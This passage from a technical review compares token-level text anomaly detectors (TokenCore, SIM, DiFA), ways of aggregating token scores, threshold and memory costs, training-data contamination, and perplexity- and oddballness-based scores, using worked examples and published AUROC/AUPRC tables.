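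The results of later detectors also rule out smoothing as the main problem with gibberish. Using only BERT vectors, SIM has an AUROC of 98.4% on the gibberish set and one part of DiFA has 98.6%. The vectors must therefore contain information that distinguishes gibberish from in-distribution text, but TokenCore's distance fails to capture it.

The way TokenCore merges word pieces may be partly responsible. Suppose every coordinate of a piece's vector is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. The largest of five such values averages 1.16, so a word made of five pieces would have unusually high values in nearly every coordinate. ECOD would detect this easily because it looks for extreme values in each coordinate.

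But the largest of five values also varies less than a single one, with a variance of 0.45 instead of 1, so two five-piece words are typically two thirds as far apart as two one-piece words. If the memory bank contains texting slang or rare names, which BERT also splits into several pieces, a gibberish string will have a close neighbour and get a low score. Real coordinates are neither independent nor Gaussian, so this is only a possible explanation. It would be easy to test by averaging the pieces instead, or by using the number of pieces as the anomaly score.

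### Training on artificial anomalies

SIM, published in September 2026, uses the same kind of merged BERT vectors as TokenCore but trains a network to score them. Yan and colleagues argue that many errors affect only a few of a vector's 768 coordinates, so a distance summed over all the coordinates dilutes the errors' effect. The plain Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness when an averaged embedding is unusual in only one direction.

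SIM cuts each token's vector into m blocks of equal length. With 12 blocks, for example, each would contain 64 numbers. Three learned matrices turn each block i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. SIM then replaces the block with a weighted sum of all the values:

uᵢ = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √(d/m)) vⱼ

Here d is the length of the whole vector. SIM uses the same kind of attention as a transformer, but applies it between parts of a single token's vector rather than between tokens. A small network then takes all the new blocks together as input and computes the anomaly score s.

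The blocks have no natural meaning, because the order of BERT's coordinates is arbitrary. Reordering them consistently throughout the network would give an equivalent model, but SIM would then cut the vectors into different blocks. SIM also uses the same three matrices for every block, which treats the first coordinate of one block like the first coordinate of the next, although the two have no special connection. If SIM works equally well after a random shuffle of the coordinates, its advantage comes from a more flexible network and not from isolating meaningful parts of the vector. Yan and colleagues do not report such a test.

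The network also needs anomalies to train on, and SIM makes them by moving the vectors of normal tokens. For a token with vector z, it finds the K nearest neighbours zⱼ in the same training batch and adds up the directions that point away from them:

r = Σⱼ (z − zⱼ)

It then moves z in that direction, by a distance proportional to the average distance D from the neighbours:

z′ = z + β D r / ‖r‖

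Finally, it rescales the result so that the artificial anomaly is as far from the batch mean μ as the original token was:

z̃ = μ + (z′ − μ) · ‖z − μ‖ / ‖z′ − μ‖

Suppose μ is (0, 0), z is (4, 3) and its only neighbour is at (4, 1). Then r = (0, 2) and D = 2, and with β = 1 the token moves to (4, 5). Its distance from the mean has grown from 5 to 6.4, so SIM shrinks the vector to (3.12, 3.90), restoring its length to 5. Without this rescaling, the network could learn to recognise artificial anomalies by their distance from the mean alone.

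The rescaling cancels any movement directly away from the mean. If the neighbour were at (3.2, 2.4), on the line between the mean and the token, the artificial anomaly would end up where the token started, and the network would have to learn opposite labels for the same vector. An artificial anomaly could also land near a normal word that isn't in the batch.

The training loss for a batch of B tokens is

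L = (1/B) Σᵢ [(1 − yᵢ) |tᵢ| + yᵢ max(0, a − tᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for an artificial anomaly and 0 for a normal token, a is a fixed margin, and tᵢ is the standardised score (sᵢ − μ_ref)/σ_ref. The loss pulls the scores of normal tokens towards zero and pushes those of artificial anomalies above a. If a is 5, a normal token with t = 0.3 adds 0.3, an artificial anomaly with t = 2 adds 3, and one with t = 6 adds nothing.

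Yan and colleagues compute μ_ref and σ_ref from 5,000 random draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The mean is therefore close to 0 and the standard deviation close to 1, so t is almost the same as s. They present the standardisation as a way to measure how far a score is from those of normal tokens, but neither μ_ref nor σ_ref is computed from actual scores.

SIM's token-level AUROC averages 81.8%, compared with 72.1% for TokenCore in the same experiments. Most of the gain comes from the gibberish, and on reviews SIM is worse, at 74.8% against 81.9%. To find out which parts matter, Yan and colleagues replaced them one at a time. These are the token-level AUROCs, with their result for TokenCore added for comparison:

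| Version | SMS | Reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SIM | 98.4% | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| Ordinary network instead of attention between blocks | 49.4% | 71.4% | 59.8% |
| Gaussian noise instead of the directed movement | 49.4% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| Standard classification loss instead of SIM's | 60.6% | 59.5% | 62.9% |
| TokenCore | 70.3% | 81.9% | 64.0% |

Every reduced version does worse than TokenCore on every dataset, and several are no better than chance. The directed movement matters most. Gaussian noise nearly always increases a high-dimensional vector's distance from the mean, so a network trained on noisy vectors may learn to measure mostly that distance.

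Oddly, an ordinary network performs at chance on gibberish, while a plain nearest-neighbour distance on similar vectors reaches 70.3%. Attention between blocks may be essential, or the training may be fragile and Yan and colleagues may have tuned it only for the full method. They report the average of three runs but not how much the runs varied.

The best value of β also depends on the anomalies. A large β works best for grammar and reviews, and a small one for gibberish. A user who has only normal text can't tell which to choose.

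### Separate scores for form and meaning

DiFA, also from September 2026, is based on the idea that a corrupted string and an inappropriate word need different tests. It computes a form score and a meaning score for each token and combines them.

The form score uses 16 features. Ten describe the string, including its length, its shares of digits, capital letters and punctuation, and how often characters repeat. The other six compare the word's BERT vector with those of the two words on either side, for example by their similarity and relative length. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of these features from those of normal tokens.

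These features suit gibberish better than ordinary misspellings. *DiFA* gives "recieve" and "gr8t" as examples of words the string features can identify. The digit makes "gr8t" stand out, but "recieve" contains the same letters as "receive", so the two words have the same length, shares of each character type and number of repeated letters. Only the six context features could distinguish them.

The meaning score uses BERT vectors alone. An encoder and a "teacher" decoder learn to reconstruct the vectors of normal texts. A smaller "student" decoder then learns to reproduce the teacher's output, again on normal text only. If h is a token's vector and h_T and h_S are the outputs of the teacher and the student, the score is

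s = D(h_T, h) + D(h_S, h_T)

where D(a, b) = ‖a − b‖² + λ(1 − cos(a, b)). The first term is high when the teacher reconstructs the token badly. A powerful teacher may also reconstruct abnormal tokens well, however, which would keep the first term low. The second term is there for such cases, because the student has learned to copy the teacher only on normal text and is likely to differ from it on anything else.

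The two scores have different scales, so DiFA converts each into a measure of how rare it is among normal tokens. If N of the R reference scores from normal training tokens are at least as high as the new score, then

p = (1 + N) / (1 + R) and e = −log p

Suppose 3 of 999 reference scores are at least as high as the token's score. Then p = 4/1000 = 0.004, and the evidence e is 5.5. If 499 are at least as high, p = 0.5 and e = 0.7. This step prevents common oddities from dominating. A number such as "2026" is an extreme value for the digit feature, but if 2% of normal tokens are equally extreme, its evidence is only 3.9. One drawback is that every token above the highest reference score gets the same evidence, 6.9 here, no matter how far above it is.

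A small network then reads the evidence for a token and chooses two weights between 0 and 1, α and γ. The final score is

s = α e_meaning + (1 − α) e_form + γ √(e_meaning · e_form)

The last term raises the score of tokens that look abnormal in both respects. With evidence of 1 for meaning and 5.5 for form, and with γ = 0, the score is 5.05 if α is 0.1 and 1.45 if α is 0.9. A poorly chosen α can therefore hide an obvious error. The network learns to choose the weights by training on artificial anomalies, which DiFA makes by altering the characters of normal words, replacing their vectors, or both.

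DiFA's average token-level AUROC is 91.9%. *DiFA* also reports how well each of the two scores does alone:

| Score | SMS: AUROC / AUPRC | Reviews: AUROC / AUPRC | Grammar: AUROC / AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | 98.6% / 26.0% | 90.8% / 24.8% | 57.5% / 3.4% |
| Form only | 95.0% / 13.0% | 78.9% / 38.8% | 94.4% / 25.1% |
| Combined | 99.2% / 45.8% | 89.1% / 46.8% | 87.4% / 11.6% |

On the text messages, the combination works better than either score alone, with a much higher AUPRC. The artificial anomalies may help here because their altered characters resemble the gibberish in the test.

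On grammar, combining the scores lowers AUROC from 94.4% to 87.4% and cuts AUPRC by more than half. The set is small, but the loss is probably real. The isolation forest does no better than chance on this set, so its AUPRC of 3.0% suggests that about 3% of the words are labelled as errors, or about 50 words if the 165 test sentences average ten words each. The Hanley–McNeil formula then gives AUROC standard errors of about 2 points for the form score and 3 points for the combination. The standard error of the 7-point difference should be smaller than if the two AUROCs were independent.

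The artificial anomalies may explain the loss. A typical grammatical error is a correctly spelled word in the wrong form, like *DiFA*'s example of "issues" in "a social issues". Such a word resembles a replaced vector more than an altered string, so the network may learn to rely on the meaning score, which performs close to chance on grammatical errors.

The reference scores could add to the problem, because they come from the tokens the two decoders trained on. The decoders will usually reconstruct those tokens better than new ones, especially with only 135 training sentences. If a typical new normal token has a higher meaning score than 90% of the references, its evidence is 2.3 instead of 0.7, which adds noise to the combined score. Taking the reference scores from normal sentences kept out of training would avoid this.

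The form score's success on grammar is surprising, because string features cannot show that a correctly spelled word like "issues" is wrong. The result must come mainly from the six context features or from a quirk of the dataset, such as errors tending to fall on longer words. Separate results for the ten string features and the six context features would help show which explanation is right.

The reviews are similarly puzzling because the form score has a higher AUPRC than the meaning score, 38.8% against 24.8%, although their anomalies are supposed to be about meaning. The negative reviews may contain more errors than the positive ones, so the form score may find some complaints by their spelling mistakes, capital letters or exclamation marks. One of the complaints in *DiFA*, for example, contains the misspelling "Tastless".

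### Comparing the token-level results

Yan and colleagues and *DiFA* do not test their detectors against each other, although the two papers have three authors in common. Both use the datasets of Cao and colleagues and vectors from the same BERT model, and these are their published token-level results:

| Detector | SMS: AUROC / AUPRC | Reviews: AUROC / AUPRC | Grammar: AUROC / AUPRC | Average: AUROC / AUPRC |
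|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCore, original | 67.9% / 1.4% | 82.7% / 5.3% | 63.7% / 4.1% | 71.5% / 3.6% |
| TokenCore, re-run for SIM | 70.3% / 1.4% | 81.9% / 4.8% | 64.0% / 3.8% | 72.1% / 3.3% |
| SIM | 98.4% / 28.7% | 74.8% / 17.8% | 72.1% / 5.2% | 81.8% / 17.3% |
| DiFA | 99.2% / 45.8% | 89.1% / 46.8% | 87.4% / 11.6% | 91.9% / 34.7% |

DiFA is ahead on all three sets, but the experiments may have used different test texts. Yan and colleagues reran all the older detectors, and some results changed a lot. For the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours, AUROC on reviews was 80.1% in the original experiments and 66.4% in the rerun. This method involves no randomness, so either the data split or the settings must have differed.

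*DiFA* apparently copied its older results, since they are identical to the original ones. It also chose its model using validation data, but the original experiments had no validation set. If the validation data came from the test texts, DiFA's results and the copied ones come from different texts. However, TokenCore's two averages are less than a point apart, so differences of this kind probably don't explain a ten-point gap between DiFA and SIM.

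On reviews, SIM's AUROC is 7 points lower than TokenCore's, yet its AUPRC is almost four times as high. This can happen when a detector ranks some abnormal words at the very top but many others far down, because AUPRC depends mainly on the top of the ranking. Someone who reads only the most suspicious words would prefer SIM, while someone who needs to find nearly all the complaints might prefer TokenCore.

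For locating errors, AUPRC is usually more informative than AUROC because abnormal words are rare, making up only about 1% of the words in the text messages. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of abnormal words and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 words, so only 15% of the flagged words would be abnormal. On this set, SIM has an AUROC of 98.4% but an AUPRC of 28.7%, which is lower than the 38.8% of GPT-4.1-nano, a small general-purpose language model. DiFA's AUPRC of 45.8% means that, averaged over all levels of recall, slightly under half of the words it flags are gibberish, while on grammar only about one flagged word in nine is an error.

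## How do token scores become a decision, and at what cost?

A system has to accept or flag a whole text, so a detector that scores tokens needs an aggregation rule to combine their scores into one number, which it compares with a threshold. Cao and colleagues define a text as anomalous if it contains at least one anomalous token or if it departs from normal text as a whole, and these two conditions favour different aggregation rules.

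### Mean, maximum and the rules between them

Suppose two texts of five tokens have the scores (1, 1, 1, 1, 9) and (3, 3, 3, 3, 3). The first contains one very odd token, and the second is slightly odd throughout. The mean and the maximum rank them in opposite order, and two other rules fall between these extremes. Top-k averages the k highest scores. Log-sum-exp computes

s(x) = (1/β) log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(β sᵢ)]

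where s₁ to sₙ are the token scores and β is a positive constant.

| Rule | (1, 1, 1, 1, 9) | (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.6 | 3 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 0.05 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Top-4 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-2 | 5 | 3 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 1 | 7.4 | 3 |
| Maximum | 9 | 3 |

Top-k equals the maximum when k is 1 and the mean when k is the number of tokens. Log-sum-exp approaches the mean as β approaches zero and the maximum as β grows, much like attention pooling in AP-OOD. In this example, the two texts switch order when β is about 0.07.

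Some versions of log-sum-exp leave out the factor 1/n, which adds (log n)/β to the score. With β = 1, a 400-token text in which every token scores 3 would get 9.0, the same as the five-token text with one token at 9.

### The effect of text length

The maximum has a similar problem even without such a term, because a longer text has more tokens that could score high. Suppose token scores in normal text are independent and a threshold on the maximum wrongly flags 5% of normal texts with 20 tokens. The same threshold would flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of normal texts with 100 tokens and 64% of those with 400.

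With a single threshold, the maximum produces false alarms mainly on long texts, while the mean produces them mainly on short texts, where it varies more. If token scores are Gaussian and a threshold on the mean flags 5% of normal texts with 20 tokens, it flags about 21% of those with five tokens and 0.01% of those with 100.

One correction is to ask how unusual the maximum is for a text of that length. Let F(m) be the share of normal tokens that score m or less. A normal text of n independent tokens has a maximum of m or less with probability

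F(m)ⁿ

and this probability can serve as the score. Suppose that one normal token in 1,000 scores higher than m. A text with a maximum of m then gets 0.98 if it has 20 tokens and 0.67 if it has 400. With a threshold of 0.95, the detector flags the short text and accepts the long one.

This correction needs a large sample of normal tokens, because for a text of 400 tokens the threshold must be a score that fewer than one normal token in 7,800 exceeds. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the formula will usually overcorrect. A simpler approach is to group held-out normal texts by length and set a separate threshold for each group. Neither TokenCore nor SIM corrects for length, but DiFA gives the logarithm of the text's length to the network that combines its scores.

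### Which rule works best?

TokenCore averages the token scores. Yan and colleagues chose the maximum for SIM because abnormal tokens often make up less than 1% of the data, so averaging would hide them. DiFA computes four scores, using the maximum, top-k, log-sum-exp and a rule called adaptive pooling. For each text, a small network then computes four weights that add up to one, and the final score is the weighted sum.

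The network bases its choice on nine numbers, including the four scores, the text's length, the mean of the token scores, and measures of how sharply they peak. It trains on artificial anomalies, some with one altered token and others with several, so that training covers both concentrated and spread-out abnormality.

*DiFA* also applies the simpler rules to the same token scores, which isolates the effect of aggregation:

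| Rule | SMS: AUROC / AUPRC | Reviews: AUROC / AUPRC | Grammar: AUROC / AUPRC | Average: AUROC / AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79.7% / 36.3% | 93.3% / 43.2% | 75.8% / 33.5% | 83.0% / 37.7% |
| Maximum | 89.5% / 48.4% | 97.1% / 88.0% | 70.6% / 29.8% | 85.7% / 55.4% |
| Top-k | 87.1% / 45.6% | 97.3% / 81.6% | 76.9% / 35.4% | 87.1% / 54.2% |
| Learned mixture | 90.7% / 52.4% | 97.8% / 88.9% | 73.1% / 37.9% | 87.2% / 59.7% |

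Using the maximum token score instead of the mean makes the most difference on the restaurant reviews, where it doubles AUPRC. When a review contains only a few words of complaint, averaging dilutes their scores.

On grammar, the mean has a higher AUROC than the maximum, possibly because the sentences are short, so averaging dilutes an odd token less. An error may also change the BERT vectors of the words around it, which would spread the evidence over several tokens. But with only 30 abnormal sentences, differences of this size could be due to chance.

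The learned mixture barely beats top-k in average AUROC but leads by 5.5 points in AUPRC, so it mainly improves the top of the ranking. The mean helps set the weights but isn't one of the four scores in the mixture, which may be why the mixture has a lower AUROC than the mean on grammar. Top-k is a reasonable default when there are no suitable artificial anomalies to train on.

*DiFA* also varied how sparse the anomalies were in the text messages. DiFA's document-level AUROC stayed high, while TokenCore's and the isolation forest's fell markedly. The paper attributes the difference to DiFA's aggregation, but the three detectors also score tokens differently, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

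The same difficulty affects comparisons between the published document-level results:

| Detector | Rule | SMS: AUROC / AUPRC | Reviews: AUROC / AUPRC | Grammar: AUROC / AUPRC | Average: AUROC / AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCore, original | Mean | 58.6% / 20.7% | 95.9% / 75.0% | 65.5% / 26.2% | 73.4% / 40.6% |
| TokenCore, re-run for SIM | Mean | 60.6% / 20.1% | 95.7% / 65.1% | 64.5% / 25.7% | 73.6% / 37.0% |
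| SIM | Maximum | 88.5% / 48.3% | 95.8% / 83.1% | 70.1% / 35.4% | 84.8% / 55.6% |
| DiFA | Learned mixture | 90.7% / 52.4% | 97.8% / 88.9% | 73.1% / 37.9% | 87.2% / 59.7% |

SIM beats TokenCore by 11 points in average AUROC, but part of that lead may come from using the maximum. Running TokenCore with the maximum would be an easy way to check, but none of the three papers reports this test.

SIM's results on reviews show that good document scores don't always require good token scores. SIM ranks individual words of complaint worse than TokenCore does by AUROC, yet its document-level AUPRC is 18 points higher in the same experiments. When the highest token score is used as the document's score, one high-scoring word is enough to catch a review, even if the detector misses the rest of the complaint. When Yan and colleagues replaced SIM's attention between blocks with an ordinary network, document-level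 AUROC fell only from 95.8% to 95.2% on reviews, but from 88.5% to 45.6% on the text messages.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Setting the threshold on held-out texts is especially important for a memory bank. Every training word has a distance of zero from its stored copy, so a threshold set on training texts would flag nearly every new text.

As with abnormal words, most alarms can be false when OOD texts are rare. AP-OOD has an FPR95 of 12.9% on CNN and Daily Mail articles, so it flags 87.1% of them at a threshold that accepts 95% of BBC articles. If 1% of 10,000 articles come from CNN and the Daily Mail and the rest come from the BBC, AP-OOD raises 87 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% of its alarms are real.

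In general, if a share π of the texts is OOD, the detector catches a share r of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the ID texts, the precision is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

The following table compares AP-OOD with a detector that catches every OOD text at the same threshold:

| Share of texts that are OOD | Real alarms, AP-OOD | Real alarms, all OOD texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 69% |
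| 1% | 15% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Even an FPR95 of zero would hardly improve precision, because the threshold fixes the number of false alarms. If OOD text is rare, the operator needs a threshold that flags fewer ID texts. When 1% of texts are OOD, AP-OOD would have to keep 99.1% of ID texts and still catch 87% of OOD texts for half its alarms to be real. AUROC and FPR95 don't show whether it can do both.

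Stricter thresholds also require more held-out text. Among 1,000 normal texts, 50 score above a threshold that keeps 95%, but only one scores above a threshold that keeps 99.9%, so the stricter threshold would depend almost entirely on one or two unusual texts.

Whether 15% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system only adds a warning to the summary, 495 unnecessary warnings in 10,000 articles may do little harm. If a person has to read every flagged article, nearly six out of seven readings are wasted.

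### Memory

Storing a vector for every token is expensive. For 100,000 training texts of 400 tokens, with 768 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, a memory bank takes

100,000 × 400 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 123 GB

One pooled vector per text takes 0.3 GB. Searching the bank is also slow. A new text of 400 tokens requires 400 × 40 million = 16 billion distance calculations, compared with 100,000 for pooled vectors. (Cao and colleagues write that the difference grows quadratically with both the number of training texts and their length. By their own formula, it grows quadratically only with length, if training and test texts are equally long.)

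The high memory use comes from the memory bank, not from token-level scoring itself. With 768-dimensional vectors, the main part of SIM's network has about 590,000 weights, or 2.4 MB, however many texts it trains on. DiFA must store its networks and its reference scores. If it keeps two four-byte scores for each of the 40 million training tokens, the scores take 0.32 GB.

AP-OOD computes its prototypes from the token embeddings of the whole training set. To avoid loading them all at once, Hofmann and colleagues pool each batch separately and average the results, weighting each batch by its sum of exponentials. This gives exactly the same result as pooling all the batches together. For example, if one batch has a pooled value of 2 and a sum of 30, and another has a pooled value of 4 and a sum of 10, the combined value is (2 × 30 + 4 × 10)/40 = 2.5. Once the prototypes are computed, the detector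 needs only its learned vectors and one prototype per head.

### Making a memory bank smaller and faster

Cao and colleagues suggest approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is faster but less accurate because it examines only a small part of the bank. It doesn't reduce memory use unless the index also compresses the vectors. The search can miss the closest stored vector and return a more distant one, so its errors can only raise anomaly scores. Developers should therefore set the threshold using the same approximate search they will use in deployment.

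Subsampling the bank reduces both memory and search time. Keeping a random 1% of the tokens would shrink it from 123 GB to 1.2 GB. Common words would still have thousands of stored examples, but a name that occurs three times in the training texts would have only a 3% chance of keeping at least one. Random subsampling therefore makes rare normal words look anomalous. PatchCore, the image detector that TokenCore adapts, instead selects vectors that are spread out, which helps keep rare examples but would also tend to keep any anomalies in the training data.

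Another approach replaces long vectors with short binary codes. The Simplified Isolation Kernel (SIK), from Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel*, works on one embedding per text, in four steps:

1. Pick ψ training embeddings at random.
2. Draw a sphere around each one that reaches to the nearest of the others.
3. Record a 1 for a new text if it lies outside all the spheres, and a 0 otherwise.
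4. Repeat this t times with new samples. The score is the share of ones.

In one dimension, suppose the sampled points are 0, 1 and 5. Their nearest neighbours are 1, 1 and 4 units away, so the spheres cover everything between −1 and 9. A text at 1.5 gets a 0 and a text at 10 gets a 1. A text that lies outside the spheres in 150 of 200 rounds scores 0.75. The 200-bit code takes up 25 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes for a BERT vector.

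An older method, the Isolation Distributional Kernel, also records which sphere a text falls into. With 256 spheres per round, this needs 51,200 bits instead of 200. In a test on spam text messages, SIK reduced training time from 115 to 8 seconds and the reported training memory from 1,235 MB to 0.5 MB. Test time stayed almost the same, at 46 seconds, because both methods must compare each text with the same sphere centres.

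The 0.5 MB apparently leaves out the centres themselves, which SIK needs to score new texts. With so many random draws, nearly all of the 3,162 training embeddings become centres, and even at 768 numbers each they would take almost 10 MB. In a second speed test, on film reviews, SIK took 9.6 seconds on an ordinary processor and the local outlier factor took 30.6. But that test used only four spheres per round. In their accuracy experiments, Cao, Yang and colleagues tried between 32 and 512, which would make scoring considerably slower.

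With OpenAI embeddings, SIK averaged an AUROC of 85.4% over seven datasets, about the same as the local outlier factor's 85.8%. Its accuracy can depend heavily on ψ. On spam messages, AUROC rose from 76.7% with 16 spheres to 89.7% with 256.

For tokens, 200 rounds of 256 spheres would require storing at most 51,200 vectors, or 157 MB instead of 123 GB. Whether 256 examples per round can represent the variety of words in normal text is untested. In *LLMs Meet Isolation Kernel*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues use a related binary code to search for relevant documents, with up to 16 times less memory and 16.7 times faster retrieval. These gains may not carry over to anomaly scores, because a search engine can tolerate small errors in distance if the right documents still rank highly.

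### Measured runtimes

Hofmann and colleagues timed AP-OOD on batches of 32 articles with 512 tokens each, using one A100 graphics processor:

| Step | Time per batch |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.52 ms |
| AP-OOD | 6.58 ms |
| Summariser's encoder | 28.43 ms |
| Generating the summaries | 34,940 ms |

AP-OOD is about 13 times slower than the Mahalanobis distance but still much faster than the encoder that produces the embeddings. Longer articles widen the gap between AP-OOD and the encoder, because AP-OOD's runtime grows linearly with length while the encoder's grows quadratically.

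When AP-OOD scores the article, the system can skip generation for anything it flags. By these figures, this saves time overall if the system skips more than about one article in 5,300. Hofmann and colleagues also write that the encoder takes about 10% of total inference time, which doesn't match the table. At that ratio, the system would need to skip more than about one article in 39 to save time, and a detector that flags 5% of normal articles would still do so. The version of AP-OOD that scores the summary can't save this time, because the system has to generate the summary first.

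SIM and DiFA have been timed only on the small grammar set. Yan and colleagues report a total runtime of 0.77 seconds for SIM, compared with 0.86 seconds for ECOD. TokenCore was slightly faster than SIM, and LUNAR took more than twice as long. *DiFA* places its detector in the fastest group, just behind a few simpler methods.

We can learn little from these tests about large-scale use. If the 135 training sentences average ten words, TokenCore's bank holds only about 1,350 vectors, so searching it takes very little computation. With 40 million vectors, TokenCore would need about 30,000 times as many comparisons per word, while SIM's computation per word would stay the same. SIM's runtime also excludes the BERT pass, because the embeddings are computed once and stored.

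### Anomalies in the training data

All these detectors assume that their training texts are normal, but someone who collects thousands of reviews will probably include a few complaints by mistake. If one complaint about rude staff gets into TokenCore's memory bank, the word "rude" in a similar complaint will have a close neighbour and get a low score. A larger k would make this less likely, but normal words that occur fewer than k times would then get higher scores.

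Yan and colleagues tested contamination on the grammar set by adding Gaussian noise, with three times the standard deviation of the data, to as many as 10% of the training token vectors. All detectors got worse, but SIM with 10% contamination still did better than any of its rivals with clean training data. *DiFA* reports a similar test on the text messages, where DiFA's document-level AUROC declined gradually and stayed well above those of TokenCore and the isolation forest.

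Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for real contamination. If each of the 768 coordinates is independent with a standard deviation of 1, two normal vectors are typically about 39 units apart, while a new normal vector is about 92 units from a noisy one. The noisy vectors lie where neither normal nor abnormal words occur, so they are almost never the nearest neighbour of a new vector. For TokenCore, the test therefore amounts to deleting up to 10% of the memory bank. Complaints in the training data would do more damage because they resemble the complaints the detector has to find.

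Yan and colleagues themselves found that Gaussian noise makes poor artificial anomalies for training SIM, so there is little reason to expect it to represent real anomalies in the contamination test.

Cao, Yang and colleagues ran a more realistic test, mixing real spam into the training emails at rates from 1% to 5%. SIK's AUROC declined gradually but stayed above 95%, while the Isolation Distributional Kernel was more stable. A sphere centred on a spam email can cover other spam, and it is likely to be large because an unusual email is usually far from its nearest neighbour. If 1% of the training emails are spam, a random sample of 256 contains at least one spam email in 92% of rounds, compared with 28% for a sample of 32. Using fewer spheres per round should therefore make SIK more robust, though it also made SIK less accurate on the text messages.

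The same kind of test would be easy to run on the token-labelled reviews. Adding five of the 50 complaints to the 525 normal training reviews would give a contamination rate of about 1% and leave 45 complaints for testing.

Contamination can also distort the threshold. Suppose that 1% of the held-out texts are unnoticed anomalies and all of them score above every normal text. A threshold that accepts 95% of the held-out texts still flags every anomaly, but one that accepts 99.9% misses nine out of ten anomalies.

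Developers who can't clean the training data may be able to correct the detector's output instead. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* proposes EPHAD, which adjusts a trained detector's scores using evidence gathered at test time. EPHAD doesn't need the training data or an estimate of how many anomalies they contain.

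## Can a language model's own probabilities or judgement do the job?

The detectors in the last few sections read a model's token embeddings and add a component such as a memory bank or a small network. Two simpler options are to use the probabilities a language model already computes for every token, or to ask a chat model whether a text belongs. A single model's probabilities are unreliable, but comparing the probabilities from two models works much better. Asking a model works well for sorting customer requests, though the tests described below used models that are old by late-2026 standards.

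### Perplexity

Perplexity summarises a model's token probabilities in one number. If pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t, based on everything before it, a text of T tokens has

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ]

Four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 have a perplexity of about 2.8, equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A higher perplexity means a less probable text, so perplexity can serve directly as an OOD score.

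Perplexity's earlier successes on background shift came from language models that scored the incoming text. For a summariser, Ren and colleagues compute perplexity on the summary the model writes, so it measures the model's confidence in its own output, and a model can be confident about a bad summary. The AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 42.4%, so summaries of these OOD articles tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles. Stock phrases like "All images are copyrighted" may be part of the reason, since each word is easy to predict from the one before. Perplexity did better on Newsroom (66.5%) and Reddit posts (90.9%), but the Mahalanobis distance on the same summaries beat it on every dataset.

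Hofmann and colleagues got a similar AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail, 41.7%, with an FPR95 of 77.8%. Although the score ranked articles worse than chance, it flagged 22% of the OOD articles at the usual threshold, compared with 8% for the Mahalanobis distance computed from the articles themselves. Some OOD summaries must therefore be far more probable than normal summaries, and others far less probable.

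For translation, the two papers disagree:

| OOD text | AUROC of perplexity, Ren and colleagues | AUROC of perplexity, Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Software documentation | 34.3% | 91.3% |
| Film subtitles | 35.9% | 91.3% |
| Medicine | 36.3% | 73.1% |
| Koran | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| News discussions, first set | 49.6% | 72.8% |
| News discussions, second set | 49.4% | 73.4% |
| News articles | 57.0% | 59.2% |
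| Law | 39.2% | 45.1% |

A reversed sign in one paper wouldn't explain this, because the results on the Koran would then conflict instead. Training length might explain it, though this is a guess. Ren and colleagues trained their model for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000, and a longer-trained model may be more confident about everything it writes. Perplexity's good reputation in translation depends on one of the two papers. Hofmann and colleagues also write that perplexity outperforms every embedding method except AP-OOD on the generated translation. This is true for FPR95 but not for AUROC, where the nearest-neighbour distance averages 74.4% and perplexity 72.3%.

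They explain the difference between the tasks by saying that an article has many acceptable summaries, while a sentence has few acceptable translations. This points to a general fault in perplexity, which mixes harmless uncertainty about which of several good outputs to choose with uncertainty caused by unfamiliar input. If ten openings for a summary are equally good, even a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.1, and the perplexity at that point is 10 however familiar the article is.

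Perplexity also averages over tokens, so one very unlikely token can have little effect on it. Adding one token with a probability of 0.0001 to 99 tokens with a probability of 0.5 raises perplexity only from 2.0 to 2.2.

Perplexity is better suited to deciding which outputs to withhold than to detecting OOD inputs. Ren and colleagues found that it works reasonably well for this when the inputs are in-distribution, but that combining it with an embedding-based OOD score works much better when the inputs shift.

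### Oddballness

Both faults are easier to fix one token at a time. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, start from the fact that an improbable event isn't always a strange one. Every deal in bridge is extremely improbable, but some deal has to happen. They therefore compare a token's probability with those of the alternatives. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to all possible tokens, the oddballness of token i is

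ξᵢ = Σⱼ max(0, pⱼ − pᵢ)

Only tokens more probable than token i add to the sum. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01. If it is one of 100 equally likely tokens, every difference is zero, so its oddballness is zero. If the only alternative has a probability of 0.99, its oddballness is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Perplexity doesn't distinguish the two cases, and neither would DATE's ideal score, because both depend only on the token's own probability.

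Their examples in words are the gaps in "I was born in …, a small village" and "I was born in New … City". Hundreds of names fit the first gap, each with a low probability, while anything but "York" is odd in the second. Oddballness still catches a word that doesn't belong among the names. If 100 village names share 99.9% of the probability equally and "seventeen" has the remaining 0.1%, the oddballness of "seventeen" is about 0.90.

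A correct but less common word is a harder case. If a model gives "big" a probability of 0.9 and "large" 0.05, "large" has an oddballness of 0.85. Many of the thresholds that Graliński and colleagues used would flag "large", since most were between 0.79 and 0.95.

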